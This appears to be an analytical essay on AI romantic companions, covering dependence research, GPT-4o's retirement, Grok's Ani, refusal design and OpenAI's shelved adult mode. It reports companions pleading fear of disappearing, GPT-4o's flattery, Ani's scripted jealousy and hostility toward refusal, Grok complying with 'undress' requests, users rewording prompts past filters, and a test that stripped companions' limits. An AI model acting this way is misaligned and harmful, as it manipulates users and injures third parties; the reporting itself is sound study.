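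These accounts show that someone who starts using ChatGPT for a job application can end up with it as a partner, and that some people value the relationship highly. They don't show how often such relationships go well. About half of the interviewees described past trauma, and eight volunteered that they were neurodivergent, so they may have had more to gain than most users. People whose companions hurt them have less reason to stay in a forum for people happy with theirs, or to answer its surveys. It is also unknown how these 13 people would have fared without a chatbot.

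### Keeping a companion the same

OpenAI updates ChatGPT for everyone, and most users don't have a partner there, so those who do work hard to keep their companions consistent. They keep "memory documents" outside the app that record milestones, private jokes and who the companion is, and prune them when they grow too long for the model to use. They also write standing instructions for how the companion should behave, and after an update they repeat certain phrases to bring back its old manner. One participant wrote "glow" instead of "love" to avoid setting off the safety filters, and others added a note that they knew the relationship was a simulation.

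When this failed, some moved the companion to Claude, Grok, Gemini or a model on their own computer by copying over its instructions and memories. One participant's companion said all the same things on Grok as on ChatGPT, "maybe a little less poetic". Another participant had to accept that their companion would be a little different.

The companions often helped with this work. Some asked their users to create memory documents, and some wrote that they were afraid of disappearing, which made users feel closer to them and probably more willing to spend hours on it. These pleas have much the same effect as companion apps' claims to be hurt when a user says goodbye, though most of them came from ChatGPT, which was not sold as a romantic companion.

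### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model behind many of these partners, from ChatGPT with little warning. GPT-4o was warm, spontaneous and funny, but also sycophantic. OpenAI had called one version overly flattering. Users protested widely. Participants told Lee and colleagues that their companions had been "lobotomized" or "censored", and one felt mocked for oversharing. Others preferred the new model, including one who was glad the companion no longer flattered mindlessly.

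A third of the posts and comments that Lee and colleagues collected discussed model changes and how to cope with them. The forum's tone had been getting slightly more positive before the release, and it grew steadily more negative afterward. Part of that change may be an artifact of sampling. The researchers combined the forum's highest-scoring posts with its newest ones, so the earlier months probably contain more posts that members had voted up.

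The complaints also reflected worries that people had held for years before GPT-5. In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) analyzed 3,383 Reddit posts about people's own AI romances, written from 2017 until five days after GPT-5 appeared. Over those years, discussion had already shifted from intimacy toward platform rules, technical problems and real-life consequences.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake, and promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired GPT-4o. He thought heavy use was fine if people's satisfaction with their lives rose over the years. It was bad if they felt better after each conversation while the chatbot nudged them away from their longer-term well-being, or if they wanted to use it less and felt they couldn't.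 This standard makes users' long-term welfare the target, and checking it would take years of data on the same people.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, acknowledged that losing it would frustrate some of them, and pointed them to newer models whose warmth they could adjust. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people, though many of them may simply have liked the model's prose.

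Fifteen days' notice was better than the overnight change at Replika in 2023, and about what the Chinese platforms gave in July 2026. It was enough time to save conversations and rebuild a companion elsewhere, but probably not "plenty" for someone who had spent two years with the same partner. OpenAI justified the retirement by low use and better successors. If it also thought that GPT-4o's flattery was bad for people, that was a stronger reason to remove the model, and telling users so would have helped them judge their own reliance on it.

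### Does a companion amplify what the user brings?

Some people in these relationships recover from a bad breakup and others stop seeing their friends. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation based on interviews with 30 people, mostly young women, recruited from the Chinese-language platform rednote. Their AI partners were on ChatGPT, general assistants such as Doubao, and romance apps such as Xingye, and ten participants also had a human partner. The researchers argue that a companion intensifies the state a user arrives in, so it helps someone who wants to heal but isolates someone who wants to withdraw. They think the outcome is also influenced by whether users notice what the relationship is doing to them and whether they talk to other people who have AI partners.

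One woman had modeled her companion on a violent former partner whom she missed. Over time she reshaped it into more of a guide. She said she had gone from suicidal thoughts to confidence and had learned to stay calm when people complained to her at work. Another woman's therapist first suggested that she chat with an AI and later warned her against relying on it too much. She said she had become selfish and quick to take offense. She spent less time with her dog because a simulated pet made no mess. She called her companion a tool, was not in love with it, and never believed it had feelings.

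The amplifier idea is a useful warning against asking whether companions are good or bad in general, but it is hard to prove wrong as an explanation. The researchers asked people what state they had been in before the relationship only after it had begun, and in hindsight anyone who did well can seem to have been ready to grow. The first woman's story fits the idea badly, since she arrived in despair and the companion seems to have reversed it. Several people also had both good and bad outcomes. A man who said his companion had helped him recover from school bullying was among eight participants who admitted that they now had less desire to see friends or family.

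The theory also understates the product's role. Pang and colleagues call the technology agnostic, yet one participant's companion asked how soon she would replace it with a more advanced AI, and another went quiet whenever its user mentioned going out with female friends. A designer can add or remove such behavior regardless of the user's state.

A trial could test the idea by measuring people's moods and social habits before assigning some of them a companion. If companions amplify existing tendencies, people who were withdrawing at the start should get worse and those who were recovering should get better. The British trial's average effect of about zero on emotional health could reflect such a split, or it could mean that the companions had little effect on anyone.

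### Which roles go with signs of addiction?

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for addiction in 248,830 posts from seven Reddit forums. They used a language model to extract 8,207 exchanges between people and companions and identify the companion's role in each. They also used it to look for six signs that the psychologist Mark Griffiths uses to describe behavioral addiction: the activity dominates a person's life (salience), they use it to change their mood, they need more of it over time (tolerance), they feel bad without it (withdrawal), it damages other parts of their life (conflict), and they fail when they try to stop (relapse).

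Romantic partners made up 31% of the exchanges, second to friends at 36%. Among the exchanges with romantic partners, 38% showed mood change, 29% salience and 15% strong attachment, which the researchers used in place of tolerance. Disruption of daily life was most notable in other roles, appearing in 25% of exchanges with a companion acting as a coach, 19% with a protective "guardian" and 17% with a friend.

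This might mean that an AI coach does more damage than an AI boyfriend. A simpler explanation is that people look for a coach when their lives are already in trouble, and mention the trouble in the same post. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

Agarwal and colleagues also define signs of addiction broadly. One user sent her AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito, and his reply left her "blushing and squirming" and unable to concentrate at work. They count this as two signs, mood change and salience, though many people have reacted the same way to a text from a human. The posts come from people with something to report, 62% of them are from the Replika forum, and the researchers took only popular posts from the much larger Character.AI forum. The percentages therefore describe what people write about on Reddit and are weak evidence of how many users are addicted.

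### Telling reliance from overreliance

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems by reading the conversations themselves. They define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for support and for help with one's feelings, which may be harmless. It becomes overreliance when it grows more intense or becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's independence. They record harm separately, so they don't assume that relying heavily on a companion hurts the user.

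Five coders examined 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They looked for 14 behaviors related to overreliance and 35 kinds of harm that were linked to the AI in the conversation. At least one of the behaviors appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but harm appeared in only 10.5%.

The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the two most common behaviors, sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, made up 62% of all instances. The coders gave one user the second label for asking a character about its life as a spy. Signs closer to dependence were rare. Users said they had no need to talk to others in only five histories. The coders found compulsive return to the AI once. Five of the histories contained about 60% of all the messages that showed any of the behaviors, so a company that looked only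 at its average user would miss the people it should worry about most.

Harm may be more common than 10.5%, because a conversation contains only what the user types. A man who skips dinner with his brother to chat has no reason to mention it. Half of the histories with usable dates also covered no more than a few hours, which is too short to show anyone becoming dependent. Volunteers chose what to donate, and the researchers left out 41 histories that consisted only of role-play, where sexual use was probably more common.

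Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could find these behaviors. The models did well on 12 of the 14 but failed on compulsive return and having no need to talk to others, for which there were almost no examples. Those two are among the most important for recognizing dependence, so for now a company can't rely on scanning messages and would have to ask users.

### A test for harmful dependence

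Three questions about the past three months would separate most cases of harmful dependence from ordinary attachment.

| Question | Ordinary attachment | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| *Control.* What happens when the user tries to cut down? | They manage it, perhaps unhappily | They keep setting limits and breaking them |
| *Displacement.* What has the companion replaced? | Television, or other things they don't miss | Sleep, work, money or people that still matter to them |
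| *Loss of access.* What happens when the companion is unavailable or changes? | They are sad, but carry on | They can't work, sleep or find comfort anywhere else |

Dependence is harmful when the first two warning signs occur together. A user who can't cut down but loses nothing by it has a strong habit, while one who gives up sleep for a companion but could stop tomorrow is making a choice, possibly a poor one. The signs should last at least three months or so before they count as harmful dependence, because people in the first weeks of any romance neglect their friends.

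Distress at losing access should not be enough by itself. Anyone would be distraught if a husband came home with a different personality, and many people who grieved for GPT-4o may have been sleeping well and seeing their friends until August 2025. The third question is still useful because a company can use the answers to judge how dangerous a sudden change would be, and so which users need a slower one or a person to talk to.

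Griffiths's list overlaps with this test, since relapse is a failure of control and conflict is a form of displacement. The test leaves out salience and mood change because they occur in every happy love affair.

The family therapist would probably pass. The woman with the dog shows a clear warning sign of displacement, but she rejected her therapist's advice to rely on the AI less, so her statements don't show whether she could cut down. A user who has never tried to cut down could find out whether they can by spending half the usual time with the AI for a week.

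Whether a companion is displacing something important depends on what the user values, and the companion may have changed those values. It helps to compare the answer with what the user said they wanted when they signed up, and to ask somebody who knew them then. The dog owner's partner and friends had noticed the change in her too.

### Is chatbot romance good for people?

The best-known defense, *In Defense of Chatbot Romance* (Sotala, 2023), predates most of this research. Sotala, who worked for a company that makes coaching chatbots, argued that a chatbot may be worse than a good human partner but is better than an abusive one or none. Loneliness can make people too desperate or hopeless to date, so relieving it might help them find someone. He compared emotional needs to hunger. A starving person thinks only of food, but after some good meals he can think about other things. Similarly,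 what looks like addiction to a chatbot may be the initial excitement of having a need met. On this view, users mostly know what is good for them, and those with needs a chatbot can't meet will notice and look elsewhere.

Critics of AI companions imagine a young man who has trouble finding a girlfriend, tries an AI one and stops looking. A year later he feels he is missing out and leaves her, but the women he meets seem distant and dull compared with her, so he goes back. If enough men and women do the same, they argue, fewer people will form couples and have children. They add that companies earn more if he stays, and that the harm from social media became obvious only when the products were too popular to regulate. They want companies to show that the technology is safe before it spreads. The strictest critics would bar most people under 30 from signing up unless a psychotherapist recommends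 it.

The interviews support parts of the defense, since some people used a companion to recover and then turned back to others. One of Pang's participants said her relationship with her human partner had improved once the AI had eased her stress, and another deliberately used hers to practice what she found hard to say to people. The comparison with hunger has less support. Someone who has eaten enough should want less, but some people in the British trial came to want the chatbot more while enjoying it less, and companions didn't reduce loneliness in two trials that lasted longer than a week.

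Sotala seems right that people often know when something is wrong. The dog owner described her own decline more sharply than most critics would, but she kept using the companion, and the student on Maoxiang kept returning to her jealous professor. Knowing what is good for them helps people only if they can act on it. Flattery can also make it harder to know, since a companion that always takes the user's side may persuade him that the relationship is good for him.

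The evidence for the social harm is even weaker. These studies include hardly any of the lonely young men who are the main concern. Eleven of the 13 people whom Lee and colleagues interviewed were women, the most common age group was 35 to 44, and several were married. None of the studies measured whether people with AI partners date less or have fewer children than they otherwise would. These gaps don't refute the prediction, which concerns better products and a decade of use, but they leave a weak basis for barring everyone under 30. Researchers could run a trial in which some applicants wait for their companion, and compare how many dates each group goes on.

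The comparison with social media is also flawed because people stay on a social network for their friends, whereas someone with an AI partner can take the instructions and memories to another company, as several of Lee's participants did. This makes it easier to leave a bad product, but it also makes romance harder to regulate one product at a time. Some of those who left ChatGPT chose Grok and praised it for having fewer guardrails, so a rule that drove romance off the more cautious platforms could send people in love to the least cautious one.

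## Ani, RealDoll and whether a machine should say no

Grok, where some people took their ChatGPT partners, also has its own. The best known is Ani, an animated blonde in a short black dress whom Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. She flirted from the start but would not strip to her lingerie until a user had earned enough points. So Ani could say no, in a way, but a user could overcome her refusal by talking to her for longer.

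Two other makers have handled refusal differently. RealDoll, an American sex-doll company, says some of its next robots will teach their owners about consent. The makers of an AI replica of the adult performer Sophie Dee designed it to refuse what she would refuse.

### A score, a lesson and a copy

Ani's points worked much like those in a phone game. Users earned them for long conversations, sharing their hopes and dreams, and remembering earlier topics, according to online guides cited in Conger's *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*. *Complete Guide to Ani*, a blog post by the software vendor CyberLink, gives a scale from −10 to +15 with five levels, and *Ani*, a fan page by Tech Dev Notes, puts the lingerie at level 5. Neither source is official, but Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, also found in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) that time spent talking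 raised the relationship level. Keeping up a "streak" unlocked more clothes, and the app sent notifications inviting users to resume sexual scenes.

Grok's website exposed xAI's instructions for Ani, as 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported. In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin verified some of the instructions from the site's source code. In them, Ani was "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and expected the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". A longer copy on a blog, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, includes lines that bear on consent. Ani should "be explicit and initiate most of the time" and avoid asking users whether they are comfortable with a topic, because this "feels unnatural". If a user is rude, one line has her turn cold and say "That's enough", while another has her shout expletives.

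Carlos, a married man who talked to Ani four or five times a day, came to regret their sexual conversations and told her he wanted no more of them. He told Conger that she "went berserk", swore at him and acted jealous, which is roughly what her instructions call for. xAI had written a character who would punish a user for refusing, whereas Replika's companions had often ignored the refusal. Carlos deleted his chat history, which also erased Ani's memory of him. Ani was still available when Common Sense Media finished its tests in January 2026.

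RealDoll's new robots are not yet on general sale. For *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries*, Fullerton (2026) interviewed Sue Ennis, who took over the company in March. In October twelve owners were testing the robots, which Ennis expected to cost between $21,000 and $24,000. Each is a sex doll with a robotic head that can talk, blink and turn. The same character continues in a phone app, and owners will be able to load in a chatbot partner they already have. Some of the robots can give spoken lessons on consent. According to the article's summary, they also "won't have sex until you've learned about consent". But the robots can move only their heads, so they can say that they refuse but can't physically stop anyone.

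A performer's replica starts from limits that a real person already has. If she won't do a certain kind of scene on camera, the replica should refuse to describe her in one. Of the three designs, this comes closest to the limits that escorts set for themselves. But an escort can enforce her limits in person, while a performer has to rely on whoever runs the software. She may also change her mind about an act after users have paid for it. A decent contract would let her add a limit at any time or withdraw the replica altogether.

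### Whom a refusal protects

Chatbot refusals serve different purposes, though people tend to argue about them as if they all had the same one. Asking who would be worse off if the companion complied usually settles who may lift the limit.

| Whom the refusal protects | Example | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Stopping at a bedtime the user chose | The user, preferably at a calm moment |
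| A third party | Declining to help find out where an ex lives | Nobody in the conversation |
| A real person whom the companion would depict | Declining to play a woman who turned the user down | That person |
| The company | Avoiding explicit scenes to stay in an app store | The company |
| Possibly the machine | Ending a scene of prolonged abuse | Unclear |

An adult user should generally be able to change a limit that protects only him, and he should also be able to impose one. Alex Cardinell, who founded the companion app Nomi, told Conger that users can withdraw consent "extremely safely by just closing the app". That makes the app safer to leave than a bad date. But Carlos wanted to keep talking to Ani without the sex, and closing the app would have ended the conversation too.

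Companions do badly at protecting real people. For *The Partner Who Cannot Refuse*, researchers at Diverting Hate, an American nonprofit that works against online radicalization, posed as a man whom a woman called "Jess" had turned down. They asked characters on three apps to play her. CrushOn.AI was writing explicit scenes in her voice by the second prompt, and had her confess that she had always secretly wanted him. Character.AI's version blamed the rejection on her own insecurity. Kindroid's character at first insisted that she wasn't Jess, but later called the rejection "a stupid, blind mistake". If Jess had been a real woman, the chatbots would have taken back her refusal in her name without her knowledge.

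For a time xAI had these priorities backward. Ani, a fictional character, kept her dress on until level 5. But an employee who worked with Grok's image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that it often received requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that it complied about 90% of the time. In January 2026, X and xAI restricted such edits of real people in places where such edits are illegal.

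Limits that protect the company change with its interests. Apple bans overtly sexual material from its App Store, but 9to5Mac's *Grok may be breaking App Store rules with sexualized AI chatbots* reported that the store listed Grok as suitable for ages 12 and up when Ani appeared. Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026) reports that Apple will require an 18+ rating for companions that offer romantic or sexual interactions by January 12, 2027. The rule gives companies a reason to keep children out, but no reason to make their companions refuse adults anything. xAI has had commercial reasons to refuse very little. Musk promoted "user active seconds", which measures the time people spend conversing with Grok. In June 2026, two former employees told The Information that more than half of Grok's traffic involved pornographic or other adult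 material, according to Herald Business.

A refusal could protect the machine only if a language model can fare well or badly, and nobody knows whether it can. Anthropic has nonetheless let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution. A company that took the possibility seriously would study how its model behaves across many characters, including whether it leaves abusive scenes whenever it has the option. A character's complaints are poor evidence because the company can script them, as xAI did with Ani's "That's enough".

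### Does compliance carry over to people?

Diverting Hate argues that an AI companion that can't refuse also harms people who never use the app. A man who talks to one every evening gets whatever he asks for, though he may have to ask twice, and gets no practice accepting a refusal. When he then meets a woman with her own opinions and limits, she seems like an inconvenience, and he may pressure her as he did the chatbot.

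Diverting Hate tested how easily companions give up their limits by sending each app eight commands in a row, telling the character that she had no personality, no opinions and no limits except those the user gave her. CrushOn.AI and Character.AI agreed to every step, and Character.AI's companion declared that she had "no boundaries or limits". Only Kindroid's character resisted, saying "I'm not yours to own". In another scenario, the user described women as disloyal by nature. Character.AI and Kindroid disagreed, but both turned gentler once he said he felt judged. The group sees this as a collapse of resistance. That seems harsh on Character.AI, which told him he was not a misogynist "for feeling hurt", since this is true and doesn't endorse what he said about women.

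The experiment used 102 prompts, too few to rank the apps. More importantly, the researchers played all the men themselves, so the experiment tested how chatbots respond to such users and can't show how the chatbots affect them.

The usual reply is that people can tell fantasy from reality. A woman can write a story about a vampire who obeys her every command without expecting the same of her husband, and couples agree beforehand to act out scenes of total obedience. Carlos knew the difference too, and tried to explain to Ani that she was an AI companion and that "this is real life".

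This reply works better for an evening's story, in which the user plays a part, than for a year in which he speaks as himself to a companion he calls his girlfriend. Companions can also affect what people do offline. Vivian, who talked to Grok's male companion Valentine every day, told Conger that she had started wearing makeup and writing poetry again. If a companion can revive good habits, it could presumably encourage bad ones. Musk expects a beneficial effect offline, and has predicted that Grok's companions will raise the birth rate.

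There is little evidence for either prediction. Diverting Hate cites one study suggesting that frequent users may come to see partners as ideal only if they suppress their own needs, and another suggesting that long use may change what people expect from offline relationships. The group also compares companions to pornography, which the law professor Clare McGlynn says "writes our sexual scripts", and links pornography to a rise in non-consensual strangulation during sex. Even if pornography did cause that rise, companions may not have a similar effect. Unlike a video, a chatbot answers the user personally, which could make its influence stronger, but it can also refuse him.

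None of the trials described earlier measured whether people became worse at accepting a refusal. The Replika trial relied on participants' own accounts of their friendships and collected none from their friends.

Researchers could test for carry-over by randomly giving people who already use companions either one that agrees to everything or one that keeps a few steady limits. After two months, each participant would ask a stranger for a favor, and the stranger, who works with the researchers, would decline. Observers who didn't know which companion the participant had used would count how often he asked again. Participants' human partners could also report whether they felt more pressure than before. The researchers should report separately on people who were already controlling, since the argument is mostly about them. Without such results, the possibility of carry-over justifies some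 caution in design, but it's a weak reason to deny adults a compliant character.

### Problems with a scripted no

Even if compliance does carry over, it doesn't follow that companions should act out refusals, because users also learn from how those refusals end.

In a level system, a refusal lasts only until the user earns enough points to unlock what he wants, such as an outfit. On CyberLink's scale, a user who starts from zero and earns two points a day would reach the maximum of 15 in eight days. There is nothing wrong with a slow love story, but Ani's story presents the delay as her own reluctance and then has persistence overcome it, so what looks like her consent is really a reward for using the app. A company could keep the slow pace without this pretense by letting users choose at the start how quickly the romance should develop.

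A companion without levels can reward persistence as well, if its limits leak. Language models vary their answers, so a model may refuse a request several times and then grant it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model that refuses 95% of the time has a 64% chance of giving in at least once in 20 attempts. According to Diverting Hate, some users who like violent or coercive fantasies prefer breaking a chatbot's restrictions to using a platform that already allows the same content. A company should therefore set few fixed limits and back up the important ones with checks outside the model.

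RealDoll's version also lets an owner carry on after the doll refuses, in which case he would be acting out what the lesson is supposed to prevent. A doll that said nothing would at least not give him a refusal to override. Having to pass a lesson once before sex could also suggest that consent is a formality to complete at the start. It would be better to teach him about people, perhaps in the app, with examples such as a partner who agrees and then changes her mind halfway through.

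Refusals can also mislead users about what a companion is. Kindroid's "I'm not yours to own" sounds healthier than Character.AI's surrender, and it may give a controlling user something to think about. But it implies that the character has a will the user could violate, and the evidence for that is no better than it was for Victor, the Kindroid character who denied being paid for. A companion can refuse truthfully, for example by saying that it won't impersonate a real woman, but claiming to have a headache would be deceptive unless the user had asked for a partner who sometimes isn't in the mood. Someone might want this for realism, or to practice hearing no before he starts dating again, and he would know that the headache is part of the story.

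### "If you love me"

A hypothetical user has told his companion to stop at midnight. At 11:50 he asks her to play Jess, a woman who turned him down. She declines, and he writes that if she loved him she would drop all her limits. She might reply in three ways.

| Approach | Reply |
|---|---|
| Feigned hurt | "How can you say that? You're breaking my heart. Do I mean so little to you?" |
| Policy | "I can't help with that request because it conflicts with our content guidelines." |
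| Plain and warm | "Loving you in our story doesn't change this. Jess is a real person, so I won't play her. Midnight was your own idea, and you can change it tomorrow. Shall we go back to the lighthouse?" |

The hurt reply makes a claim about suffering that the company has no grounds for. It also implies, as the user assumes, that her limits depend on how she feels about him, so the obvious next step for him is to apologize, be sweet to her and ask again. A company that counts active seconds might still prefer the hurt reply, since a quarrel and a reconciliation take longer than a clear answer.

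The policy reply is honest about where the limit comes from, and it gives him no lover's feelings to appeal to. But the abrupt change from a girlfriend's voice to a help desk's may hurt him, since Replika's users took a similarly flat line as rejection. The policy reply also doesn't make clear that he can change his own bedtime but not the protection of Jess.

The third reply gives a true reason for each limit, tells him which one he set, and offers something else to do for the last ten minutes. It puts off changing his bedtime because he is asking in the middle of an argument. Its weakness is that the words "in our story" help only if he knows it is a story. If he seems to believe that she really loves him and is holding back, the companion should step out of character, as it should when he sincerely asks "Are you real?", and explain that the company set the rule about real people.

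He may well ask again. Her second answer can be shorter, but it should be the same answer in the same tone. Turning cold would punish him for asking, and offering a more explicit scene to make up for the refusal would reward him for pushing. After a few more attempts, she could suggest stopping for the night.

Researchers could show all three replies to people who use companions and record how often they repeat the demand and how they feel about the exchange the next morning. Ratings collected immediately would be a poor guide, because a user who has just demanded something would probably rate a companion that said yes above all three.

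## OpenAI's shelved adult mode and developers' written rules

OpenAI planned to unlock sexual content with an age check, whereas Ani's users unlocked her lingerie by talking to her. ChatGPT had avoided explicit material since its launch. In early 2025 OpenAI loosened its policy in the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. Under the new version, "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited", according to Wilkins in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*. But ChatGPT still declined to write explicit scenes for adults.

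In October 2025 Sam Altman announced on X that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults from December, on the principle that it should "treat adult users like adults". Critics such as the investor Mark Cuban objected at once, and Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age limits on R-rated films. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, reports that Altman still meant to refuse content that harms others, and wanted to let users pursue their long-term goals "without being paternalistic".

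The film comparison works for a single erotic story but less well for a partner, because a film ends after two hours and keeps no record of who watched it. Altman drew a similar line in August 2025, when he said he was proud that OpenAI had not given ChatGPT a "sex bot avatar", an example of the short-term temptations that could raise revenue but conflict with the company's long-term goal. He could answer that a written story is not an avatar, and according to TechSpot he did stress that the new mode would not turn ChatGPT into a porn generator. But the version planned for December was also going to act like a friend, in a very "human-like" way, for anyone who wanted that. This combination of humanlike friendship and written sex scenes is most of what Replika had been selling.

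One of the customers impatient for the change asked ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT replied that it would never allow explicit content again. The customer posted about this on OpenAI's forum under the title *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*. A model has no special access to its maker's plans, so the answer was probably a guess, but it left a paying adult with contradictory statements from the same company.

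### Why OpenAI shelved it

OpenAI moved the launch of adult mode from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. In late March, the Financial Times reported that the company had postponed the launch indefinitely, a month after withdrawing GPT-4o. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes what went wrong.

Engineers had trained the models for years to avoid sexual content, and found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When they added sexual material to the training data, the models also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. This problem is fairly predictable, since a model trained on a large collection of erotica also learns from any such scenes in it.

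The age check was weak too. OpenAI relied on software that estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT, and in internal tests it was wrong about 10% of the time. The harm depends on which users it misclassifies. If 50 of every 1,000 users were minors and the software misclassified a tenth of each group, it would let in five minors and turn away 95 adults. The adults could show an identity document, but the minors would have no reason to report the mistake. On an app with a billion users, the same rates would let in five million minors. OpenAI could have required a document from everyone who wanted erotica, but it would then have held records linking people's legal names to their sexual interests.

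OpenAI's advisers on well-being also worried about adults, warning that sexual conversations could lead to unhealthy attachments with serious consequences for users' mental health. At a heated meeting in January, one of them said the company might be building a "sexy suicide coach", according to press reports quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Erotic Mode* (2026). By March OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to a user's death. Some employees doubted that erotica had much to do with the company's mission.

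Investors' doubts may have been the main reason OpenAI shelved adult mode. Some asked why it would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside" when it was trying to win business customers. OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research first on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports that the company also cited a lack of hard data.

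That was true, since none of the randomized trials described earlier tested an erotic product. But a company can't learn what adult mode does to people if nobody uses it. OpenAI could run a waiting-list trial with volunteers who have proved their age. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a September article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that the project still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. OpenAI had announced no change by early December.

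### When may a company refuse an informed adult?

Paternalism means restricting someone's choice for their own good. Most of OpenAI's reasons for shelving adult mode were not paternalistic. An age check protects minors, and a filter against illegal scenes protects the company from legal trouble. A company may also decline to make something that would embarrass it, as a bookstore may decline to stock pornography. The advisers' worry about attachment is paternalistic because it concerns the good of the adult who is asking.

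John Stuart Mill discussed a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought a bystander could pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought others should warn the man and let him decide.

Adults who want a romantic companion are mostly like the man who can be warned. But the warning would have to be vague, because nobody has measured how many users come to harm. Dependence also differs from a fall because it can weaken a person's ability to turn back. Someone who makes an informed choice to start may find months later that he can't cut down. This supports measures that keep the choice open, such as limits that users set in advance, but it doesn't yet support a ban.

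OpenAI needs less justification than a government would for refusing an adult, who can go elsewhere, but the difference is smaller for a company whose app has a billion users. OpenAI itself is wary of acting as a moral judge. Explaining its approach to the Model Spec in March 2026, it wrote that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of society's good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It was writing about models that disobey, but a company makes the same kind of judgment when it withholds a product for its customers' own good.

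The strength of the case for refusal also depends on what the company refuses. People tend to discuss erotica, romantic personas and emotional reliance together, but a company can refuse any one of them and allow the others.

*Erotica* is the easiest to defend. A novelist may want one explicit chapter, and a couple may want help writing a fantasy they both enjoy. There is no good evidence that such stories make anyone dependent. Refusing erotica also does little to prevent attachment, because members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI fell in love with ChatGPT while it restricted explicit scenes. The advisers' view that sex would make such attachments stronger is plausible, and OpenAI's research could test it.

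*A lasting romantic persona* gives the user more to become dependent on, since it remembers them and is there every evening. But the user also loses more if the company refuses, as would have happened to the family therapist who called her AI relationship the most healing of her life. It is also hard to know when to refuse. Lee's interviewees had started with job applications and work problems, so no single message marked the point at which ChatGPT should have declined. If it declines late, the user goes through something like what Replika's users did in 2023. A company that doesn't want its assistant to be anyone's partner should therefore make this clear early, perhaps when the user first gives it a pet name.

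Refusing *to encourage reliance* takes the least away from the user. A man who asks for a girlfriend hasn't asked for one who makes him feel guilty about going to bed, so leaving that out is barely paternalistic. The exception is a user who asks for a scene in which someone begs him to stay because he enjoys it. The companion can play the scene and still let him go when he says he has to get up at six.

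In August 2026 OpenAI gave teenagers a version of ChatGPT that isn't allowed to suggest it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, takes this as an admission that the company knows how to make its product less harmful and chooses not to for adults. That charge is too broad, because adults may reasonably want things that a 14-year-old shouldn't have, but Elgan has a point about this rule. Nobody knows whether ChatGPT has feelings, so a sincere claim that it loves the user is no better founded with adults than with teenagers. OpenAI could extend the rule to adults, with an exception for fiction they ask for.

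### Where the refused users go

A refusal protects an adult only if he doesn't then find something worse. ChatGPT's best-known rival for adult content is Grok, with its "Spicy" mode and Ani, and The Next Web points out that many smaller, less closely watched companies already sell AI erotica. Character.AI's users may also be looking for another service, since the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei warns against AI girlfriends and boyfriends*.

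Whether withholding adult mode reduces harm depends on how many people it diverts. Suppose that a share *a* of its users would come to harm if OpenAI released it, and that a share *b* of users come to harm on the less careful products. Of the people who would have used adult mode, let *s* be the share who use one of those other products instead, while the rest do without. Withholding it then reduces the number of people harmed if

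*s* × *b* < *a*.

If adult mode would harm 2% of its users and the rivals harm 10%, withholding it helps as long as fewer than a fifth of the would-be users go to a rival. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones. ChatGPT is so widely used that many users of adult mode would probably never have downloaded a romance app, which would keep *s* low. Among people already attached to a ChatGPT partner, *s* is probably much higher, since several of Lee's participants had moved their companions to other services. So refusing may be a mistake for these users even if it makes sense for new ones. The formula also leaves out everyone who would have enjoyed adult mode without being harmed, and their enjoyment should count for something.

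### OpenAI's rules in October 2025

Two weeks after Altman's announcement, OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec that still had a rule against writing erotica. In one example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The model is supposed to write about the tension between the characters and leave out the explicit part. In a comment on the rule, OpenAI (2025) said it was exploring a "grown-up mode" that many users and developers had asked for.

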